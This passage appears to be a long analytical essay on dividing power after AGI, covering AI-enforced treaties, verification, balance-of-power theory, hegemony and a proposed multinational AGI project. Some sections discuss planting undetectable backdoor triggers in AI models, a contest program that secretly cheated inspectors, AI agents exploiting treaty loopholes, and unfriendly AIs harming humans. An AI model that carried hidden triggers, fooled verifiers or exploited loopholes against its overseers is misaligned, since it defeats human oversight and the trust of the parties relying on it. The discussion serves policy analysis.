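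It would be useful for the two sides to sign a treaty dividing power before either has AGI, while neither knows who will be ahead. But *Law-Following AI 3* argues that states' promises about what they will do after AGI are harder to believe if their AI will break the law for them. An early treaty would therefore need to cover how each side builds its AI, as well as how it uses that AI.

### Building the AI together

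If one side built the enforcing AI alone, the other would suspect a hidden way to control it. Assadi discusses a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for rivals to build "treaty bots" jointly, and uses a 2015 programming contest to show how joint building could go wrong. The contest asked entrants to write code for inspectors checking that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads. The code compared a measurement of each object with a reference and answered only "yes" or "no". It had to look honest to expert judges but secretly cheat.

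The winner's program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used the program to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, might have exposed the trick. But the two sides could still misunderstand what the specification allowed.

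A modern AI system is harder to inspect than that program because its behaviour depends on an enormous number of weights set by training, not written by hand. Interpretability researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses and sometimes trace how it reaches an answer, but they can't show that a large model has no hidden trigger. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing the model's answers would reveal.

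Joint training would help, since each side could check the data and record every step. But Assadi doubts that AI systems like today's could prove their intentions to one another by sharing their code, because they may not understand it much better than people understand their own brains. MacAskill's version of the treaty also depends on future advances in interpretability. Current research supports this step least.

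### Verifying it and responding to breaches

Once both sides trust a model, checking that a machine has an exact copy of it is much easier. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, changes if even one weight does. Some chips can also report which program they are running, although inspectors then have to trust whoever made the chip.

Inspectors can't check every machine. Suppose each side has a million military robots and the other inspects 1,000 at random. If 1% of the robots have the wrong AI, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one. If only 100 do, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of missing them all. Random inspection can therefore easily miss a small disloyal unit, which matters most if such a unit could do great damage.

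Interpretability can't find robots that a government never declared, because nobody can interpret a model they haven't found. To find them, inspectors would have to track chips, factories and electricity use, which would reveal military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* names this conflict between security and transparency as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

Most ordinary breaches would never happen, because the AI would refuse to commit them. A government that wanted to break the treaty would have to build a second army with different AI. If that took a year and its rival found out after two months, the rival would have ten months to respond. The treaty would therefore be safest if weapons took a long time to build and inspectors discovered them quickly.

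Assadi mentions a proposal, originally made for environmental treaties, that countries should deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. Deposits could deter small violations, but they probably wouldn't deter a government that expected cheating to give it control of the world. An automatic military response would be a stronger deterrent but more dangerous, because a false alarm could trigger it. If the detectors had a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63%. The treaty would need to start with milder responses and have some kind of court to settle disputes.

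Lawyers would also have to decide who is legally responsible for what the AI does. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines a proposal to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *Treaty-Following AI* favors holding the state that deployed the agent responsible. That seems more sensible for a treaty between states, since a rival state can't usefully punish an AI agent.

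Even a very good system might not last forever. For a treaty to have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to average about one in ten million. Nobody could establish a rate that low by testing the treaty for a few decades.

### Which shares are stable without a treaty

If nobody can enforce an agreement, a division lasts only if no power or coalition gains by attacking it. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of stability, which Niou, Ordeshook and Rose later called system stability and resource stability. System stability means that no state risks being eliminated, and resource stability means that no state risks losing any resources.

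In the simplest version of their theory, each side's military strength equals its resources, the stronger side wins, and leaders think ahead to what would happen after each war. A 60/40 split of resources between two powers is then unstable because the larger one can take everything, and only an even split is stable. But if attackers need more than 1.5 times the defender's strength to win, the 60/40 split is stable too.

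Suppose three powers hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the total, so any two can defeat the third. If the two largest plan to divide up the smallest, neither will let the other end up with more than half, because the one left with less would be attacked next. The largest power can therefore hope for 50/50/0 at best.

The smallest power can offer the largest the same gain without a war. If it hands over 10 points, the shares change from 40/35/25 to 50/35/15. The largest power then matches the other two combined, so neither side can defeat the other. The smallest power has lost two-fifths of its resources but kept its independence. The original division therefore had system stability, because all three powers survived, but lacked resource stability, because their shares changed.

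| Shares | Which powers could disappear | Whether shares are secure |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | The smaller | No |
| 50/50 | None | Yes |
| 40/35/25 | None | No |
| 50/35/15 | None | Yes |
| 45/45/10 | None | No |
| 30/30/30/10 | The smallest | No |

A power with 10% is safe when it has two rivals with 45% each, because it can offer either one the five points that rival needs to reach half. It is doomed when it has three rivals with 30% each, because any two of them already have a majority and it has too little to offer any of them in exchange for protection.

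Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, show that a balance of power can protect every state's sovereignty even when no one enforces agreements. They compare their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, and growth is one of the complications it leaves out. If the largest power in the 50/35/15 case grows one percentage point faster than the others, its share passes half within a year. Starting from 40%, it would take about 41 years. Its rivals could foresee this and might attack first. The book by Ordeshook and colleagues therefore includes both growth and preventive war in the theory.

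Having more powers gives weaker powers potential allies, but it also lets attackers combine. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength, a power with 40% of total strength is safe from a single rival with 60%. With three powers, one with 25% could face a coalition three times its size. A treaty is also simpler between two powers, because there is only one relationship to monitor and little doubt about who cheated. Ten powers have 45 such relationships, and each may leave it to the others to punish a violator.

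### Surprise attack and dangerous inventions

A balance of power can fail even between equals if whoever strikes first wins. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks how the Cold War might have gone if submarines had been easy to track, missiles easy to destroy and launches hard to detect. Neither superpower could have relied on surviving a first strike, so each would have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to.

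Suppose peace is worth 1 to a government and suffering a first strike is worth 0. If attacking first would leave it with 0.9, it should attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival is about to. If retaliation would reduce that 0.9 to 0.2, it should wait unless the chance is above 80%. When a government would lose little by attacking first, a mild suspicion is enough to start a war, and each government knows that the other is making the same calculation.

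Bostrom also worries about inventions that would let small groups kill millions of people. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, he argues, a few people out of billions would have used it, and civilisation as we know it would probably have ended. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states can't reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

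Each independent power has to police its own territory, which is an argument against having many of them. Suppose every power has a one in 1,000 chance each year of failing to stop a catastrophe. With one power, there is an even chance of a failure within about 690 years. The time falls to about 350 years with two powers and three and a half years with 200. Going from 200 powers to two would therefore remove nearly all the added risk of having more than one. The real difference could be smaller, because a small power might have fewer dangerous people to watch than a large one.

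Two leading powers could therefore share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They would remain rivals but jointly dominate other countries. An AI-enforced treaty between them might also provide the global governance that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need, so his argument doesn't require a single hegemon.

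Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to his paper, stresses that Bostrom argues for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, and that he also discusses their dangers.

### Cheating and slow absorption

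A government may cheat on a treaty without violating its wording. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents could exploit legal loopholes, whether or not anyone told them to. An agent that refuses to build banned weapons might still build civilian machines that it could convert into weapons in a week. Closing a loophole requires the consent of the side that benefits from it, and a treaty that nobody can amend would make its loopholes permanent too.

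A power could also disappear without a war or a violation. MacAskill notes that the owners of star systems might sell them or give them away. If a power sold a net 0.1% of its remaining resources every year, it would have half left after about 700 years and less than 0.005% after 10,000. A treaty could forbid sales of territory, but that would also block deals both sides wanted.

Governments may also merge. Assadi describes Robin Hanson's argument that national elites are merging into a single global elite, which could become a kind of world government. One sign of this is that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. The division of power could therefore end without conquest, and the people living under it might hardly notice.

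The threat may also come from a power no one expects. In 600 CE, someone wondering who might come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but, Assadi observes, would have missed the rise of Islam. Locked-in regimes could suppress new movements at home but would have less control over those that began elsewhere.

### Competition that changes what everyone values

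A division of power could also last while competition destroyed what each power wanted to protect. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Most of humanity ended up farming, though nobody had decided that it should.

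In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways digital minds might evolve to lose what people value. They could save effort by buying arithmetic, language and even decision-making from specialised programs, until no conscious mind was left. Or they might remain conscious but give up friendship, art and play because constant work was more productive. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but uses them to show that evolution won't necessarily keep producing things that people value.

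Suppose an economy that reinvests everything doubles every year, while a rival that starts at the same size spends a tenth of its income on things its citizens enjoy and reinvests the rest. After about 66 years, the frugal economy will be 100 times larger. The rival might still be rich and at peace, but Bostrom would count it as outcompeted because the frugal economy would have taken most of the unclaimed resources.

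A government can tax or ban such behaviour at home. But Bostrom argues that if this makes it less productive, selection starts again between governments. The powers that care most about growth outgrow the others, which must copy them or become insignificant. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, though his definition of a singleton would include a binding treaty among several powers.

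National lock-in makes this problem worse. A regime that can't change its values can't adapt when they put it at a disadvantage, and one that can adapt may survive only by giving up its original values. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would face this kind of natural selection. They would if some could grow by taking resources from others. If every power's resources were fixed and safe, the less efficient ones could survive unchanged.

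Assadi thinks there are three ways to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among the powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A possible example of the third is the people of the Andaman Islands, whom farmers long couldn't reach by sea. Some writers he cites hope that groups with inefficient values could compete ruthlessly for a while and return to those values once they were safe. But several generations of ruthless competition might change what these groups wanted.

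If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of the three conditions, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence is then also too weak. The chance of an evolutionary future is at least 18%, assuming that humanity survives and stays in control of its AI. To get below 1%, one would have to think that each condition had only about a one-in-five chance of failing. Assadi argues that few people have grounds for so much confidence.

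### Whether coalitions would keep many powers in balance

A more optimistic argument is that, in a world with many AI powers, a leader that could defeat any one rival might still lose to several at once. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead tends to snowball, since more land supports more cities, which support larger armies. But when people play against one another, they often see this happening and unite against the leader. The game may end with two large alliances, neither of which can break the other.

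AI powers might be better than states have been at allying against a growing threat. They could communicate instantly, recognise the threat early and perhaps prove that they would keep their promises. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, so that its weaker members would still be safe after it won.

Coalitions can work only if they can act before the leader becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Whether they can depends on how long the leader is ahead and how quickly its AI improves. If the AI's capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead makes it four times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. The slower rate currently looks more realistic, because training a successor has recently taken months and returns to more computing power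 have been diminishing. That could change if AI learned to improve itself without lengthy retraining.

An important limit of the comparison with games is that governments, unlike players, want to avoid expense as well as win. A leader can therefore buy them off one at a time, as Qin did. AI negotiators might help the leader's rivals stay united, but the leader would have them too.

Even successful coalitions would only prevent conquest. Each power would still have to stay strong enough to be a useful ally, so it would still be under pressure to give up values that weakened it. Coalitions might therefore preserve the number of powers for a very long time without preserving what any of them cared about. To remove that pressure, the powers would have to agree on how to divide resources and stop competing for them.

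### What a division would lock in

Such an agreement might fix only the borders and the number of weapons. Each side could change its laws, its religion or its form of government, and two powers might even exchange ideologies over a few centuries while their borders stayed the same. But if both had already locked in their constitutions, the treaty would preserve, for example, a democracy and a dictatorship side by side for as long as it lasted.

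A limited agreement may end up fixing more than it was meant to. MacAskill suggests that the world might at first commit itself only to a few minimal moral norms, which could lead to a much more thorough lock-in later. Verification could have the same effect, because a rival's AI is easiest to check if it never changes. A government that retrained its AI police and soldiers to reflect its citizens' new moral views would have to ask its rival to inspect them all again, and the rival might suspect that it was preparing to cheat. Governments that had meant to settle only who controlled which territory could end up keeping the same values to avoid alarming each other.

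## Which outcome would be better for the long-run future

Either arrangement could preserve something terrible. A hegemon might persecute people for a million years, and so might one of two powers that had promised never to interfere with each other. Which arrangement is better depends on who would probably end up in charge and whether anyone could correct their mistakes.

### What kind of person would rule

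MacAskill's worries about a dictator's character and lack of critics also apply to a ruler of the whole world. He adds that if such a ruler had bad values, people with better values would have nothing to bargain with. A commenter quotes and answers these points under *How to make the future better*, a forum summary of his proposals.

The commenter doubts the points about character and debate. Taking over the world with AI might require less will to dominate people and more technical foresight than past coups did, so the winner might be no worse than average. AI designed to persuade might also ruin public debate in free societies, while a dictator who wanted to improve could set up something better. These are fair replies, but the second depends on the dictator wanting correction.

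In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd argues that the struggle for power corrupts people, whereas secure power would improve them. Leopold II brutalised the Congo for rubber, and a Soviet official who promised Khrushchev three times as much meat slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed. Herd thinks a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone for resources, would get honest advice, and could make every subject richer than a king at almost no cost. He puts the probability of a good or very good result at 90 to 99%, and that of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10%.

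Those odds are less comforting than they sound, because a 10% chance of a horrible outcome outweighs a 90% chance of a good one if the horrible outcome is ten times as bad as the good one is good. The estimate is also a guess, because nobody has ever held secure, absolute power. One reader objects that someone who will hurt others for a small profit is already evil, and removing the profit doesn't change that. In the discussion of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a companion to Herd's post, another critic doubts that most people would think to ask a superintelligence for moral growth once they were comfortable.

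### Moral trade, and why threats could spoil it

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect a dictator to work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it, though they report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a dictator would. Superintelligent advisers could let people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, and their moral views might diverge much as two walkers do when they leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

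People who disagree about morality can still trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think the world is better or their moral obligations are better satisfied. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both would be pleased with the result.

The gains from dividing space between groups with different values could be enormous. Suppose most people want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the rest, both get nearly everything they want. A hegemon that held only the majority's values might leave the other galaxies empty.

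Trade achieves much less when both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as two sects that each want to build temples to a different god. It also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care handed over their resources. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, the harm from even a few carried-out threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem much and are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

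The risk of extortion is a serious objection to a lasting division of power. A hegemon could ban extortion, but it could also ban anything else it disliked.

### What one power could prevent

A global hegemon would have no equal to fight, which is a large advantage over very long periods. If a balance of power carried a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophic war each year, there would be an even chance of such a war within about 7,000 years.

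A global hegemon could also keep dangerous weapons out of circulation. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for a monopoly on power because, as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford AI that designs weapons nobody can defend against, and somebody has to stop them from getting it. The post says most people might still live well, because looking after them would cost the rulers a tiny fraction of their wealth.

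A critic replies that people have an urge to dominate as well as an urge to give. The critic argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that their economic value alone never protected them, since even slaves can do valuable work such as mining diamonds. The critic concludes that cheap offensive weapons are good. That seems reckless if one such weapon could kill millions, but the point that people's rights depend on their ability to fight back applies to any ruler with an army of loyal machines.

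Herd's post imagines the United States and China enforcing the monopoly together, so his argument, like Bostrom's about a vulnerable world, doesn't require a hegemon. Herd mostly compares one ruler with a world where nearly everyone has powerful AI. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he thought people could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely.

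A hegemon would also have time to think. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be celebrating their victory as moral progress, so we should suspect that we are still far from the moral truth. Without rivals, a hegemon could wait centuries before deciding what to do with the galaxies, though it might still decide at once. Competing powers might feel they had to hurry, and might sacrifice their own people to keep up. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes research by Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe on how competition sometimes leads states to treat their citizens worse.

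### What several powers could keep alive

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel discusses an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies benefit when some people explore unusual moral ideas. Most of these ideas will be mistaken, but a few may turn out to be advances, as the abolition of slavery did. With several powers, a movement that one of them suppresses can begin in another, and its followers may have somewhere to flee if borders are open. Two locked-in regimes that let nobody leave would still provide variety, but dissenters could not escape from one to the other.

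Suppose each power has an independent 10% chance of being terrible. With a hegemon, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under terrible rule. With ten equal powers, there is a 65% chance that at least one is terrible, but each rules only a tenth of the people, so the expected number of victims is the same.

The better arrangement depends on what the powers can do to one another. If a decent power with a tenth of the resources can use trade to achieve half of what it values, division is much better than a one-in-ten chance that the hegemon is decent. If a terrible power can extort or destroy the others, hegemony looks better. A treaty against interference would reduce that danger, but it would stop the decent powers from rescuing the terrible power's subjects.

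### Whether several AI powers would be safer

The same reasoning applies if AI systems hold the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If a single AI dominated, people would have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be friendly, and people might survive by forming coalitions with them.

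If each of ten independent AIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Having more AIs is therefore safer if a single friendly AI can protect people, but more dangerous if a single unfriendly one can kill them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AIs to one, though they accept that lasting conflict among the AIs could make humans civilian casualties.

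*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues that people can handle some bad AIs if the vast majority of computing power runs AIs that obey responsible actors, and if defenders also have the advantage. One friendly AI in ten would fall far short of that. The AIs' chances of being friendly may not be independent either, because companies that train their AIs in similar ways may make the same mistake.

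### Testing the claim about eight orders of magnitude

In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that increasing the number of people represented matters most when few are represented. They count a gain of eight orders of magnitude in going from one ruler to a hundred million people, and only about one more in going from there to all eight billion. That last step is actually a factor of 80, or nearly two orders of magnitude, but it would be about tenfold starting from the roughly 760 million people in the nine countries that MacAskill proposes as founders of an AGI project.

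Counting this way assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines that assumption with a model in which a few people, called "bodhisattvas", would devote their resources to the right values. Their rivals want just as much of outer space for an incompatible purpose. Everyone else is content with the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so the bodhisattvas and their rivals divide the rest.

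If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, N randomly chosen powerholders achieve on average this share of the possible value:

½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ]

The last column of the table supposes that one person in a million would destroy everything, and could.

| People holding power | Share of possible value | Share if one in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
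| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | almost none |

Nearly all the gain from including more people comes before 100,000, or before about a million if good values are rarer. So MacAskill and Hadshar seem right that a large coalition would gain little moral diversity by including everyone, but most of their eight orders of magnitude add little too. The model leaves out fairness, and would rate 100,000 randomly chosen oligarchs almost as highly as including everyone. Forethought also considers it unlikely that one person could destroy everything, so the last column deserves less weight.

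Real rulers are not a random sample, and they may think alike. If 100 colleagues seized power together but were only as diverse as five independent people, the expected share would fall from 1% to 0.05%. The model also counts people who control resources, which is a stronger form of power than having a vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority can ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. A hundred million voters might therefore provide much less diversity than a hundred million owners.

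### Why it matters who the hegemon is

Two dictatorships that divided the world would give power to two people's values, while a liberal democracy that became the sole hegemon might give some power to the values of millions. Who the hegemon is can therefore matter more than whether there is one.

MacAskill expects democracies to reflect, compromise and trade more than authoritarian states do. That favours the United States over China under its present government, but only if the United States remains a democracy. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human workers or soldiers.

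Hadshar described a milder version of this to 80,000 Hours. In it, Americans still vote, but biased AI systems help parties choose the candidates, and whoever offers the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar thinks this future would be much worse than one with proper representation, even if everyone were well off. People outside the country might find it hard to tell such an American hegemon from a Chinese one.

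An alliance has some protection against this, because each member fears the others and will demand checks on them. Suppose each of nine democracies has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. If they have equal votes, the chance that authoritarian governments gain a majority is about one in 1,100, compared with a one in ten chance of authoritarian control if one member can decide everything alone.

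### A multinational AGI project

MacAskill turns these ideas into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. He is tentative about the whole plan and expects many details to be wrong.

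The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

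MacAskill gives the United States this much control because he doubts it would join otherwise. But the two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks, because companies can buy equity without getting votes. If they bought all of the 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. The only remaining check on the United States would be the need for five other founders to agree.

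The treaty adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. These safeguards should work best early on, because a government that already had superintelligent help might find a way around them.

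The project is modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, under an interim agreement that it had to renegotiate. The final agreement took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

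This is encouraging, but control of satellite telephony was much less to give up than control of the world. MacAskill's treaty would require a final arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In an intelligence explosion, five years could bring decades' worth of progress. The United States could also veto any new terms, so unless it lost something when the interim period ended, it could let the talks fail and keep its majority.

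MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting weights because a country might otherwise gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote instead, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. But they acknowledge that fixed weights will stop matching populations as those populations change.

### Objections from countries left out

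The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people, and MacAskill concedes that this is unjust to most of the rest. India, the largest democracy, isn't a founder. The treaty's formula would give it about 0.9% of the equity as a country in good standing, although it has 18% of the world's population. It could buy more, but poorer countries would find that difficult.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend a coalition of democracies partly with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31% agreed. That is still a substantial minority, and people who live under a government they cannot vote for may not consider it democratic just because its own citizens can vote.

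Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stop training frontier models. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. Those that accepted would give up the technology that could protect them if the project broke its promise, which is the commitment problem that makes weaker states consider war.

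People who fear concentrated power object that the project deliberately creates a monopoly. MacAskill lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among its drawbacks compared with regulated private companies, but he still prefers the project because a monopoly could pause at dangerous moments. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that many countries could keep the technology from spreading, and thinks this alone might make the project undesirable. If the secrets leaked, members would still have a slow bureaucracy but would lose the lead that was supposed to justify it.

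### What would help in either case

Some measures are worth taking whether one power or several come out ahead. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. After AGI, so much could happen in a year that it might be better to base the limit on the amount of computation done than on the calendar. An expiry date gives a hegemon's subjects a chance to object, or rivals a chance to correct a bad treaty.

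Safeguards against coups, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, would protect a country's institutions whether it were a global hegemon or one of several powers. Governments could also agree that nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system without international consent. MacAskill suggests that some limits on space could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Countries that think these conditions will never be met would lose little by agreeing now.

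Agreements to share power or divide space are easiest to reach before anyone knows who is ahead. At that point, anyone who values each additional galaxy less than the one before should prefer a guaranteed 80% of everything to an 80% chance of getting it all. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to home insurance, which has to be bought before lightning strikes.

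People might bargain away future resources before they understand what they are giving up. To reduce this risk, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the same essay, proposes limiting the fraction of these resources that anyone can stake and requiring people to show that they understand the terms.

Early deals also conflict with the advice to make everything temporary, because a guarantee that expires after 20 years is of little use to a country that has become powerless by then. One compromise would be to make a minimum share and basic protections permanent and let everything else expire. The powers would have to agree on the minimum while each still thought it might need it.
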